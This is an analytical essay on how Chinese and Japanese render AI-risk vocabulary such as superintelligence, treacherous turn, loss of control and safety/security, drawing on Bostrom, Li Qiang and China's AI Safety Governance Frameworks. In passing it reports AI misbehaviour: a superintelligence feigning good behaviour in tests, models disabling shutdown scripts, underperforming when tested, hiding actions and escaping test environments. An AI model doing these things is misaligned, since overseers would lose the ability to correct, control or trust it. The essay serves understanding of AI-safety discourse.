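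The word order of 超级人工智能 creates a different weakness. English "artificial superintelligence" joins "super" to "intelligence", as does Japanese 人工超知能. In the Chinese term, "super" comes before the whole phrase "artificial intelligence", so it can mean just excellent AI, much as 超级对齐 ("superalignment") can mean especially thorough alignment. The ambiguity remains when the term is translated back into English. *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (Fudan University, 2025) describes a forum on "Super Artificial Intelligence", which sounds promotional. The forum's own title uses "Ultraintelligent Machine", an expression from the 1960s. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using initials in the English title of their report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*.

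### Intelligence or wisdom

Mainland Chinese writers call AI 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng, "artificial intelligence"), and Japanese writers call it 人工知能 (jinkō chinō). Both 智能 and 知能 refer to mental ability, and 知能 also appears in the Japanese term for IQ, 知能指数 (chinō shisū, "intelligence index"). In Taiwan the standard term is 人工智慧 (réngōng zhìhuì). 智慧, usually translated as "wisdom", is what Chinese speakers attribute to a good judge or an old teacher.

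Huang Hou-ming, a sociologist at National Chengchi University in Taipei, thinks it was a mistake to translate "intelligence" as 智慧 (wisdom). In *AI and Human Intelligence* (2026), his review of a book by the French philosopher Daniel Andler, he wrote "AI" in Latin letters throughout to avoid 人工智慧. He blames the engineers who chose 智慧 decades ago, and he finds it confusing to read the word on page after page of books that aren't about wisdom. He asks whether anyone would say that a thing has 智慧 merely because it can use language or is conscious. He concludes that 人工智能 is more accurate, even though it is the mainland's term.

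His complaint has serious consequences for one of Bostrom's central ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at science, strategy and persuasion, and use it all to make paperclips. Huang states the thesis as a relation between final goals and 智慧. A reader can then reject it without thinking about machines at all, because someone who turned the world into paperclips would not be wise. That reply is much harder to make with "intelligence" or 智能, because people readily accept that a criminal can be clever.

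Huang retells an example from the same part of Bostrom's book. People ask a very capable AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles so that they smile permanently. He says the danger may come from a system that has no wish to rebel but tries too hard to reach the goal it was given. He also draws on Andler, who argues that human intelligence is more than solving problems, because people also understand the situation they are in and can change it. On that account, the machine solves its problem but understands nothing about the situation. It is dangerous because it lacks 智慧, so 超智慧 is a strange name for it.

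But there are also arguments for 智慧. Bostrom's definition includes wisdom, which 智能 doesn't suggest. Everyday use has also weakened the word's association with wisdom, as in Taiwan's term for a smartphone, 智慧型手機 (zhìhuìxíng shǒujī, "wisdom-type mobile phone"). Tsai Chin-hsiung, a researcher at Taiwan's National Academy for Educational Research, describes AI as a kind of 智慧 that machines display. His article is about schools, and its title refers to AI's 善與惡 (shàn yǔ è, "good and evil").

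The word 超智慧 doesn't seem to stop anyone from imagining a dangerous machine. Huang uses 超智能 when he writes about Andler and 超智慧 when he writes about Bostrom, and he is equally worried both times. He attaches particular importance to Bostrom's idea that an unfriendly 超智慧 might realise it has to behave well in a test environment so that people will let it out. A Hong Kong librarian's introduction to the same book uses the mainland word 人工智能 for AI but keeps 超智慧 for the machine that might take control of humanity's future. The librarian always puts 超智慧 in quotation marks, perhaps because it comes from the book's title and isn't an ordinary local word. Stories about a machine that deceives or overpowers people work in either vocabulary. The "wisdom" sense of 智慧 causes trouble mainly in the abstract claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, so a Taiwanese writer making that claim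 should probably explain 智慧 first.

### Bostrom's book in Taiwan and Japan

The Taiwanese edition of *Superintelligence* is titled 超智慧:AI風險的最佳解答 (Chāo zhìhuì: AI fēngxiǎn de zuìjiā jiědá, "Beyond wisdom: the best answer to AI risk"). Tang Cheng-wei translated it for 感電出版 (Gǎndiàn Chūbǎn), a publisher in New Taipei. Huang dates it to 2023 in his text but to 2016 in his list of references. The 2016 date is probably a mistake, since Oxford University Press's paperback came out that year.

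The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong sells that paperback under a provisional Chinese title, 超智能:路徑、危險與策略 (Chāo zhìnéng: lùjìng, wēixiǎn yǔ cèlüè, "Beyond intelligence: paths, dangers and strategies"). The same page links to the published translation under the name 超智慧, so a customer could easily take them for two different books. The bookseller's title is also closer to the original, because it keeps Bostrom's subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which the Taiwanese publisher replaced with one that promises a solution.

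Japan's National Diet Library, by contrast, catalogues the Japanese edition as スーパーインテリジェンス:超絶AIと人類の命運 (Sūpāinterijensu: chōzetsu AI to jinrui no meiun, "Superintelligence: transcendent AI and the fate of humanity"). 日本経済新聞出版社 (Nihon Keizai Shinbun Shuppansha), the book publisher of the business newspaper Nikkei, published Kurahone Akira's translation in November 2017. 超絶 usually describes dazzling skill, as in the Japanese title of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, and 命運 ("fate") is a solemn word for whether someone survives. The subtitle would lead bookshop browsers to expect something grander and more ominous than an "answer to AI risk".

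Kurahone could have called the book 超知能. The katakana title avoids the echo of psychic powers, but it hides a connection that English readers see immediately. In the Japanese table of contents, AI is 人工知能 and the "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself faster and faster, is 知能爆発 (chinō bakuhatsu). Both terms contain 知能 ("intelligence"), but the word for the resulting superintelligence doesn't. Japanese newspapers also use インテリジェンス mostly for espionage. The publisher's blurb is clearer than the title because it uses 知能, describing AI with 知能 far beyond that of humans.

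### Treachery, discrimination and crankiness

*Japanese translation of AI safety terms*, a list compiled by Issa Rice, records how the Japanese edition translates about thirty of Bostrom's terms. Rice hoped that searching for these terms would lead to Japanese conversations about AI safety, since searches for the book's title return shops selling it and miss any discussion that doesn't mention it.

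Bostrom's "treacherous turn" describes a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. Kurahone translates it with an existing idiom, 面従腹背 (menjū fukuhai, "face obeys, belly turns its back"), which describes someone who outwardly follows orders and inwardly defies them. Rice points out that searching for the idiom won't lead to AI safety, because people already use it for other things. For example, it is well known as the motto of Maekawa Kihei, a former top official at Japan's education ministry, who used it as the title of a book about his career.

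The idiom is still a good choice for readers of the book because it needs no explanation and emphasizes concealment, the part of Bostrom's idea that makes testing difficult. But 面従腹背 describes a lasting condition and leaves out the turn. An official like Maekawa may live that way until he retires without ever betraying anyone. The idiom also implies resentment and leaves room for sympathy, since the orders may be bad. Bostrom's machine needs no feelings about its orders and only has to work out that obedience is the best policy for now.

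"Differential technological development" is Bostrom's advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. The Japanese translation is 技術開発の差別的進展 (gijutsu kaihatsu no sabetsuteki shinten). 差別 once meant simply "distinction", and marketers still use 差別化 (sabetsuka) for making a product stand out. In most other contexts it means discrimination, as in 人種差別 (jinshu sabetsu, "racial discrimination"), so the phrase reads like "the discriminatory progress of technology". The risk of misreading is greater in a book about AI, because readers could take the phrase to refer to the well-known problem of AI systems that discriminate. 選択的 (sentakuteki, "selective") would have avoided this with little loss of meaning. A Chinese translator could use the same two characters more safely, since 差别 (chābié) is an ordinary word for "difference".

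The machine that paralyses people's faces is an example of "perverse instantiation", in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way that its makers never intended. Kurahone translates this as 偏屈なインスタンシエイション (henkutsu na insutanshieishon). 偏屈 describes a cranky, obstinate person, typically an old man. It avoids the sexual overtones of 倒錯 (tōsaku), a dictionary equivalent of "perversion", and suggests somebody who makes trouble by sticking to his own reading of an instruction, which is fairly close to the English term's meaning. But it also gives the machine a temperament, contrary to Bostrom's warning, quoted by Huang, that we should not imagine a superintelligence as a kind of person. The noun インスタンシエイション will mean nothing to most Japanese readers apart from programmers.

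The phrase does pass Rice's test. Hardly anyone would write 偏屈なインスタンシエイション by accident, so search results for it are likely to be about Bostrom. The clumsiest terms on the list are the easiest to look up, unlike the most natural one, which is the hardest.

Katakana doesn't make a term unique either. Bostrom sorts possible superintelligences into oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out one command at a time, and sovereigns, which pursue long-term goals by themselves. In Japanese these are オラクル (orakuru), ジーニー (jīnī) and ソブリン (soburin). オラクル is also the software company Oracle, ジーニー is the character in Disney's *Aladdin*, and ソブリン normally appears in financial news, where it refers to government bonds. The Japanese edition supplements オラクル with 託宣 (takusen), a message from a god. Readers have to rely on Bostrom's explanations for the other two, as they do for アライメント ("alignment").

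Only a few terms on the list are katakana throughout. Several are calques, such as 直交仮説 (chokkō kasetsu, "right-angle hypothesis") for the orthogonality thesis. Two of the Chinese-character compounds are misleading in ways that katakana would have prevented. "Timeless decision theory", a theory of rational choice, becomes タイムレス決定論 (taimuresu ketteiron), but 決定論 is the established word for determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. "Infrastructure profusion", in which a machine covers the world with equipment that serves its goal, becomes インフラの灌流と浪費 (infura no kanryū to rōhi, "perfusion and waste of infrastructure"). 灌流 is a medical word for the flow of blood through an organ, so it looks as if someone misread "profusion" as "perfusion". Writing the term in katakana, as インフラストラクチャー・プロフュージョン, would have baffled readers without misleading them.

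### A company's goal and a petition's target

On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave a speech in Hangzhou about the road to superintelligence. Li (2025) reports his Chinese wording in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线* (Ālǐ Wú Yǒngmíng gōulè ASI yǎnjìn lùxiàn, "Alibaba's Eddie Wu outlines the path to ASI"). Wu said that general AI is only the beginning and that the 终极目标 (zhōngjí mùbiāo, "ultimate goal") is 超级人工智能, which can improve itself and surpass humans in every respect. He divided the path into three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them, and finally does what Li calls 超越人 (chāoyuè rén, "surpass people"), which begins with the same 超 as 超级人工智能.

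Afra Wang published an English transcript of the speech in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025). In the speech, superintelligence produces "super-scientists" and "full-stack super-engineers" who cure diseases and invent materials, and Alibaba builds a "super AI cloud" for it to run on. The headline of Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) calls the "Super AI Cloud" the next-generation computer. The repeated "super" makes superintelligence sound like the top item in a product range. Alibaba was planning to spend 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years, and the speech gave its customers a reason to want it. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) adds that Wu expected the energy use of the company's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032.

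Afra Wang found the speech remarkable because Chinese technology companies had rarely talked this way. Their executives preferred phrases about empowering thousands of industries, and by her account Wu was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to promote superintelligence seriously. She also thinks he borrowed much of his vision from Silicon Valley. If so, the optimism came with the borrowed idea rather than from the word 超级, though the word suited it.

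In the third stage, a system retrains itself, redesigns its own architecture and ends up beyond human ability, which is more or less what Bostrom means by an intelligence explosion. This stage alarms people who worry about superintelligence, but the transcript describes it as a source of growth and mentions no danger.

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* four weeks later. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a description Wu could have accepted, and lists worries that range from economic obsolescence to extinction. Yang and colleagues cite the statement's Chinese version among the warnings about AI,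 and by their count more than 130,000 people had signed it by 5 February 2026.

In English, the petitioners and the companies they oppose both use the noun "superintelligence", and the preamble says that leading AI companies have made it their goal. In Chinese, 超级 likewise appears both in Wu's ultimate goal and in the title of a Fudan report that warns of machines reshaping human existence. The tone comes from the surrounding words, such as "goal" and "curing" on one side and "prohibition" and "risk" on the other.

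Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is an even plainer case, because its main title doesn't name the technology. The American subtitle has "Superhuman AI" and the British one has "Superintelligent AI", but the warning is equally grim in both. A translator could use 超级智能, 超智慧 or 超知能 in the subtitle without softening it.

The choice of noun may matter more when readers don't trust the speaker. In their glossary, Yang and colleagues record a view that superintelligence is only 话术 (huàshù, "speech technique", a word for a salesperson's patter) or a publicity strategy, not a real prospect. They disagree, and say that superintelligence is moving from imagination to reality. But the view is understandable in a Chinese reader who has heard 超级 in many advertisements and then in a cloud company's keynote. That reader could dismiss the warning along with the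 promise, since both are about the same 超级智能.

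## Loss of control, and the single Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese has several competing terms for "existential risk" but one dominant term for "loss of control", 失控 (shīkòng, "lose control" or "out of control"). People used it long before anyone worried about AI. A car on an icy road can 失控, and so can an epidemic, food prices or somebody's temper. A newspaper can therefore print 人工智能失控 (réngōng zhìnéng shīkòng, "AI out of control") without explaining it.

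The English phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control. In Chinese, the subject of 失控 (shīkòng, "go out of control") is normally the thing that misbehaves, such as a car, rather than the person operating it. To make people the subject, a writer needs a longer phrase, such as 失去对人工智能的控制 (shīqù duì réngōng zhìnéng de kòngzhì, "lose control over AI"). 失控 therefore suits a system that resists its operators. It is less suited to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, because a system that people have slowly come to depend on may work perfectly throughout.

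Chinese officials also write 脱离人类控制 (tuōlí rénlèi kòngzhì, "break away from human control"). This phrase mentions humans, but the AI is still what breaks away. English-language journalists use a close equivalent, as in the Straits Times headline *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Li Qiang's two senses

Li Qiang, a military lawyer at China University of Political Science and Law, studied the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS is compiling a glossary with the American think tank Brookings.

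He found no definition of 失控 in Chinese writing on AI. In general usage, people define control and then call anything that falls short of it 失控. According to the dictionary he cites, controlling something means being in charge of it, dominating it and keeping it within bounds. A 2024 work on command and control adds that the controller must be able to assess the thing clearly and accurately and correct it along the way. AI developers would struggle to meet that requirement because the reasoning inside a large model is hard to inspect. Arguably, they have never had this kind of control and so can't lose it.

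Li Qiang then separates two senses of the word. In the first, a thing stops working according to the rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot that invents a court case isn't doing what people want, but its owner can still switch it off. A share-trading program may do exactly what its owners want and still act too fast for anyone to step in.

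His proposed definition joins the two senses with "or". An AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition covers slow over-reliance, which the everyday word doesn't describe well. But because either condition is enough, the invented court case also counts as loss of control, which makes the definition about as broad as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate.

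The first half is also very close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. Stix and colleagues treat misalignment as one of two possible triggers of a loss of control, the other being an ordinary malfunction. By Li Qiang's definition, a misaligned system is already out of control, even if it does no harm and its owner could correct it in a minute. A diagram at the end of his study instead puts loss of control and absolute control at opposite ends of a scale, but he doesn't say how far toward loss of control a system has to move before the term applies.

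### Overall and effective control

To make "control" more precise, Li Qiang borrows two tests from international law. Courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for fighters who don't belong to its army.

The stricter test, effective control, requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contra rebels. The court held that American money, training and equipment weren't enough to attribute the contras' crimes to the United States. The looser test, overall control, comes from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A state meets this test if it finances, trains or equips an armed group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, even if it never orders a particular attack.

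Li Qiang suggests substituting "the AI system" for the armed group in the tests. The analogy is natural in Chinese as well as English, because 训练 (xùnliàn, "train") applies to both soldiers and models. Suppose a company trains a coding agent, pays for its computing power and assigns its projects, but the agent picks each command itself. The company has overall control of the agent but lacks effective control over the individual commands, since it didn't order them. By the stricter test of effective control, the agent is out of control even when it works as intended. Anyone who says people must keep control of AI therefore has to specify whether they mean its work as a whole or each action.

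The analogy is seriously limited because courts apply these tests after the event to decide who is responsible, while an engineer wants to know whether anyone can stop the machine now. A state that planned a campaign may be responsible for what its fighters do even if it cannot call them back. Li Qiang's own definition depends on people's ability to intervene, which neither test measures. The tests would be more useful to a judge deciding whether a company must pay for damage caused by its agent.

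### The same study in Chinese and English

Tsinghua CISS published the study in both languages, and the two texts differ in several places. Many of those passages quote China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government-backed guidance document that has its own official English version, so the slips may not be Li Qiang's.

| Chinese text | Literal sense | English text |
|---|---|---|
| 事物（包括人、机器） (shìwù, bāokuò rén, jīqì) | "things (including people and machines)" | "a system" |
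| 目标函数失配 (mùbiāo hánshù shīpèi) | "objective-function mismatch" | "objective-function misalignment" |
| 失控风险 (shīkòng fēngxiǎn) | "loss-of-control risk" | "uncontrolled risks" |
| 人工智能失控事件 (réngōng zhìnéng shīkòng shìjiàn) | "AI out-of-control incidents" | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 如不能有效管控 (rú bùnéng yǒuxiào guǎnkòng) | "if effective management is impossible" | "Without insufficient management" |
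| 开发者定期进行测试 (kāifāzhě dìngqī jìnxíng cèshì) | "developers carry out regular tests" | "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" |

"Uncontrolled risks" is the most damaging of these, because it occurs in the sentence about threats to humanity's survival. The Chinese refers to the particular danger that AI will go out of control, while an uncontrolled risk in English is any risk that nobody is managing, such as a flood or a bad loan. The mistake is easy to make, since 失控 in front of 风险 ("risk") can name the risk or describe it. The heading of the same passage has "prevent loss of control", and a later one has "loss-of-control AI risks", so an attentive reader can work out what the sentence means, but someone who quotes it alone will get it wrong.

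The translation "incidents where AI loses control" keeps the Chinese subject. In English, the phrase suggests that the AI had control of something and lost it, or that it lost its temper. "Incidents in which AI goes out of control" would be accurate.

The word 失配 ("mismatch") comes from a white paper on AI agents. Engineers use it for parts or signals that don't match. Translating it as "misalignment" is defensible, because a mismatch between the objective function (the formula that a system learns to maximise) and what people actually want is a standard cause of misalignment. But the translation makes the white paper sound as if it belonged to the alignment literature, whose Chinese terms are built on 对齐 (duìqí, "line up evenly"). The 失 ("lose" or "fail") in 失配 works much like "mis-", which those terms have no equivalent for.

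"Without insufficient management" reverses the meaning, but readers will soon notice the mistake. The sentence about testing is a subtler problem because the English adds "required", which has no equivalent in the Chinese text. Chinese policy documents often imply "must" without stating it, so the translator may have understood the intention correctly, but the English explicitly makes testing a duty in a document that has no legal force.

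A smaller difference is in how the two versions express the likelihood of AI escaping human control. The Chinese uses 不排除 (bù páichú, "not rule out"), a cautious official expression, where the English has only "may". The Chinese heading also puts 自我意识 (zìwǒ yìshí, "self-awareness") in quotation marks, as if to keep some distance from the idea, and the English heading drops them.

### When weapons knowledge goes out of control

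One risk Li Qiang quotes from Framework 2.0 is 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 (hé shēng huà dǎo wǔqì zhīshi, nénglì shīkòng), officially translated as loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn some basic weapons theory from their training data. If a model can also look up documents before answering, extremists might use it to design, make and use such weapons.

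English-speaking AI researchers would call this misuse or proliferation rather than loss of control, because the danger comes from the model's obedience. Chinese can use 失控 here because the word applies to anything that has escaped people's control, in this case the knowledge. The two dangers need different remedies, since removing chemistry papers from the training data wouldn't make a system any easier to shut down. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Framework 2.0 would keep sensitive weapons data out of training, while for AI that escapes human control it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

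English speakers also use "loss of control" broadly. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents it can mean that an adversary has seized a nuclear weapon or that somebody has lost or stolen information. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. The Chinese usage seems strange only when compared with AI safety research in English, where the term has a narrower meaning.

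Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also groups the two dangers together. In an official commentary on Framework 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer quote, he wrote that the framework had brought AI's possible existential risks into policy. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour.

### How much has to go wrong

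Stix and colleagues tried to distinguish degrees of "loss of control" in English. They collected 12 scenarios from the literature and scored each on severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it starts). They estimated both from economic cost and warn that the resulting boundaries are not exact. Chinese writers use 失控 or 脱离人类控制 at every level, as the examples in the last column show. The placement of these examples is approximate.

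| Degree | What Stix and colleagues mean by it | An example from the Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | One robot in a warehouse goes out of control |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Terrorists use a model's weapons knowledge in an attack |
| Strict loss of control | Harm of maximum severity that lasts forever, such as human extinction | AI competes with humanity for control and wins |

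The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is the economic threshold that US agencies use to decide whether a disaster matters nationally. An out-of-control warehouse robot would normally cause far less economic damage than that. But the newer Framework 3.0, which mentions the robot, warns that a single machine's failure could spread through a fleet of vehicles or a production line and paralyse the whole system, so an incident could begin in one row of the table and end in another.

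The last row is complicated too. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because they find it too uncertain, and their only example of a strict loss of control is extinction. The Chinese scenario is about who holds 控制权 (kòngzhìquán, "the right or power of control"), which people could lose without dying. The Chinese text therefore comes closer than their taxonomy to describing a permanent dictatorship by machines.

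Stix and colleagues also fear that, without a clear definition, people will raise alarms over minor incidents and the public will stop believing warnings about serious ones. Chinese writers have more reason to worry about this, because in everyday Chinese 失控 also correctly describes a delivery robot that drives into a fountain. They therefore have to make clear which kind of incident they mean.

### Human survival in the Framework

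The AI Safety Governance Framework, 人工智能安全治理框架 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ kuàngjià), comes from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (Xīnwén 1+1: réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ, zài shēngjí!, "News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Sheehan and Singer expect much of it to become technical standards, as parts of the first version did within a year.

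The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, mentioned the possible loss of human control over advanced AI. Version 2.0, from September 2025, describes in more detail how AI's intelligence might suddenly leap beyond expectations, and how AI might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. One of its governing principles is to strictly prevent the 失控 (shīkòng, "loss of control") risks that threaten 人类生存发展 (rénlèi shēngcún fāzhǎn, "human survival and development"). An appendix lists human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI and says that people should keep the final decision.

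The two halves of this phrase roughly match the two halves of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, with 发展 ("development") in place of his "potential". So Framework 2.0 describes something close to an existential risk from AI without using any of the Chinese terms for it. The match isn't exact, because the Framework doesn't say that the harm must be permanent, and in Chinese policy documents 发展 usually means economic and social development, which a long recession caused by AI would threaten.

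TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) separates loss of control (失控) from human survival. The committee released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week, which was held in Jinan according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The principle about preventing 失控 remains, and its ending still requires that AI always stay under human control. But its example is now 智能体行为失控 (zhìnéngtǐ xíngwéi shīkòng, "agents' behaviour going out of control"), and it no longer mentions survival. The first principle now does so instead, calling for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and "human survival and development".

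This change could be read as giving survival less weight, since it is now the last item in a list and 失控 has become a practical problem with software agents. It could also be read as giving survival more weight, since it now appears in the opening principle and any AI risk can threaten it, not just loss of control. The rest of the document suggests that TC260 has become more worried. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that its speed and direction may exceed people's ability to foresee and manage them. The introduction to the principles calls for research on shared rules for 灾难性风险 (zāinànxìng fēngxiǎn, "catastrophic risk").

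Framework 3.0 also contains better evidence than its predecessor's story about self-awareness. A box on unexpected behaviour reports that some models refused to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. None of these examples requires a machine to be conscious, so even a reader who thinks conscious machines are impossible has to take them seriously.

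Yet the box lists all of this under 行为偏离预期 (xíngwéi piānlí yùqī, "behaviour departs from expectations") rather than 失控, among the risks inherent in the technology. The out-of-control robot is among the risks of using AI, and 脱离人类控制 is in a third group with AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. An English reader looking for everything in Framework 3.0 about loss of control would need to search for all three expressions, and the most relevant passage is the one whose heading doesn't mention control.

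Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The warning links the first half of Li Qiang's definition to the threat to human survival, which Framework 3.0 had separated from it.

### One word for safety and security

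The Framework's title also contains 安全 (ānquán), which translators have to interpret because it means both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns enemies. Chinese uses the same word in 交通安全 (jiāotōng ānquán, "traffic safety"), 食品安全 (shípǐn ānquán, "food safety"), 网络安全 (wǎngluò ānquán, "network security") and 国家安全 (guójiā ānquán, "national security"). German *Sicherheit* also has both meanings. The characters of 安全 mean roughly "at peace" and "whole", and neither indicates the source of the danger.

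Translators usually choose between "safety" and "security" by convention. The title page of Framework 3.0 uses "AI Safety" in the document's name and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's, translating 安全 both times. In Chinese, a committee for one kind of 安全 has taken on another, but English readers may find it odd that a cybersecurity committee writes the country's AI safety guidance. In 2025, China Daily's language column *每日一词* (Měi rì yī cí, "a word a day") used both translations in one sentence when it announced an AI "safety governance framework" during a "cyberspace security promotion campaign".

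The convention isn't firm. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) uses the name "AI Safety Governance Framework", but the text of a link in the same article is "security governance framework". The Chinese industry pledge 中国人工智能安全承诺框架 (Zhōngguó réngōng zhìnéng ānquán chéngnuò kuàngjià) has 安全 only once in its name, but its official English title is "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", as the technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported in July 2025.

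Sometimes either English word would mislead. The English contents list of Framework 3.0 has a chapter called "Inherent safety risks of AI". In the Chinese text, that chapter includes invented answers and poor explanations of a model's reasoning, which most English speakers would accept as safety problems. It also includes stolen model weights and hidden backdoors in chips, which are security problems, and countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An English-speaking AI safety researcher would probably not list American export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, but they belong under 安全 because they threaten national security, which the word also covers. The chapter on principles likewise opens with China's official 安全观 (ānquánguān, "view of security"), a phrase from its foreign policy.

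*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, notes the ambiguity of 安全 in a section on terminology and generally translates it as "safety/security" in titles. This is a little clumsy, and the reader still doesn't know which meaning is relevant, but it keeps the translator from making a choice the Chinese writer didn't make. For a title, that may be the best anyone can do. In a sentence about a particular danger, the context normally shows whether the writer is worried about accidents or attackers, and the translator should choose accordingly.

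The single word has an advantage for advanced AI, where the English distinction has become harder to draw. When an agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into somebody else's computers, its developer has a safety problem and the victim has a security problem, and 安全 covers both. A January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, can therefore compare AI 安全 with network 安全 and data 安全 as kinds of the same thing, and explain that AI 安全 is harder because its risks take more forms and its defences are still experimental. An English version would have to switch from "safety" to "security" partway through.

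### Safe, reliable and controllable

Official statements often combine 安全 with two other adjectives in the formula 安全、可靠、可控 (ānquán, kěkào, kěkòng, "safe, reliable, controllable"). Xi Jinping used it at a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, calls for AI technology to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, as quoted in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) (Réngōng zhìnéng fēngxiǎn zhìlǐ bàogào, "AI risk governance report"). Framework 2.0 uses the three-part formula in its principle about preventing 失控.

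The wording of the formula varies. Framework 3.0 calls for AI that is safe, reliable, fair and transparent. This list omits "controllable", but the preface uses the shorter 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng, "safe and controllable"). An official quoted in China Daily on Framework 2.0 used "safe, trustworthy and controllable". The three original adjectives reappeared in September 2026 in a report from the state radio broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) (Réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ kuàngjià 3.0 zhòngdiǎn guānzhù zhèxiē fāngmiàn, "What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on").

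An English reader who knows AI safety research will probably take "controllable" to mean that people can correct the system and shut it down. Ji and colleagues use the related noun 可控性 (kěkòngxìng, "controllability") in this sense for one of their four goals of alignment. But according to the researcher Matt Sheehan, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Communist Party has historically used the formula mainly for national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less for the technical safety of the systems. Another well-known slogan, 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng, "independent and controllable"), supports his reading. It describes technology that China can make and run without depending on foreigners. A chip can be 可控 in this sense even if nobody understands the software that runs on it.

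可控 can also apply to what a model writes. The measures against loss of control that Li Qiang collects from Framework 2.0 include 安全护栏 (ānquán hùlán, "safety guardrails"), which are filters that check a model's inputs and block unwanted outputs. Their stated purpose includes the 可控性 of generated content. Such a filter might stop a recipe for nerve gas or a joke about a politician, but it would do little about a system that hides its abilities from its testers.

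The formula's meaning has widened since Sheehan described it. In Framework 2.0 it appears in the same sentence as AI that threatens humanity's survival, so it now clearly includes control over machines. The older meaning remains. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A machine that obeys nobody would escape both kinds of control, but the two differ in Ord's example of a permanent world dictatorship, where the machines might be perfectly safe, reliable and controllable in the dictator's hands.

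### What to call an AI safety institute

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other countries followed. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* searched for discussion of these institutes under two Chinese names, 人工智能安全研究所 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ) and 人工智能安全研究院 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūyuàn). The names differ only in the last character, and both end in a term for "research institute". Either name could equally well be translated as "AI security institute".

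In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security. If a Chinese journalist translates both "safety" and "security" as 安全, the old and new names are identical. Translating "security" as 安保 (ānbǎo, "security protection") would show the difference, but that word makes people think of guards at a stadium.

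The ambiguity also makes it hard to recognise a Chinese counterpart by its name or by the titles of its tests. FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category for "safety and values". It checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks and crimes or reveals private information, which a British or American institute might also want to know. It also checks for content that is "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP". CAICT's platform tests for gender bias and violent content, and apparently also for "appeals for rights" by the model, which may reflect concern about loss of control. All of this is called 安全 work, so a foreign institute that wants to cooperate has to read the list of tests to find out whether they concern dangerous machines or censorship.

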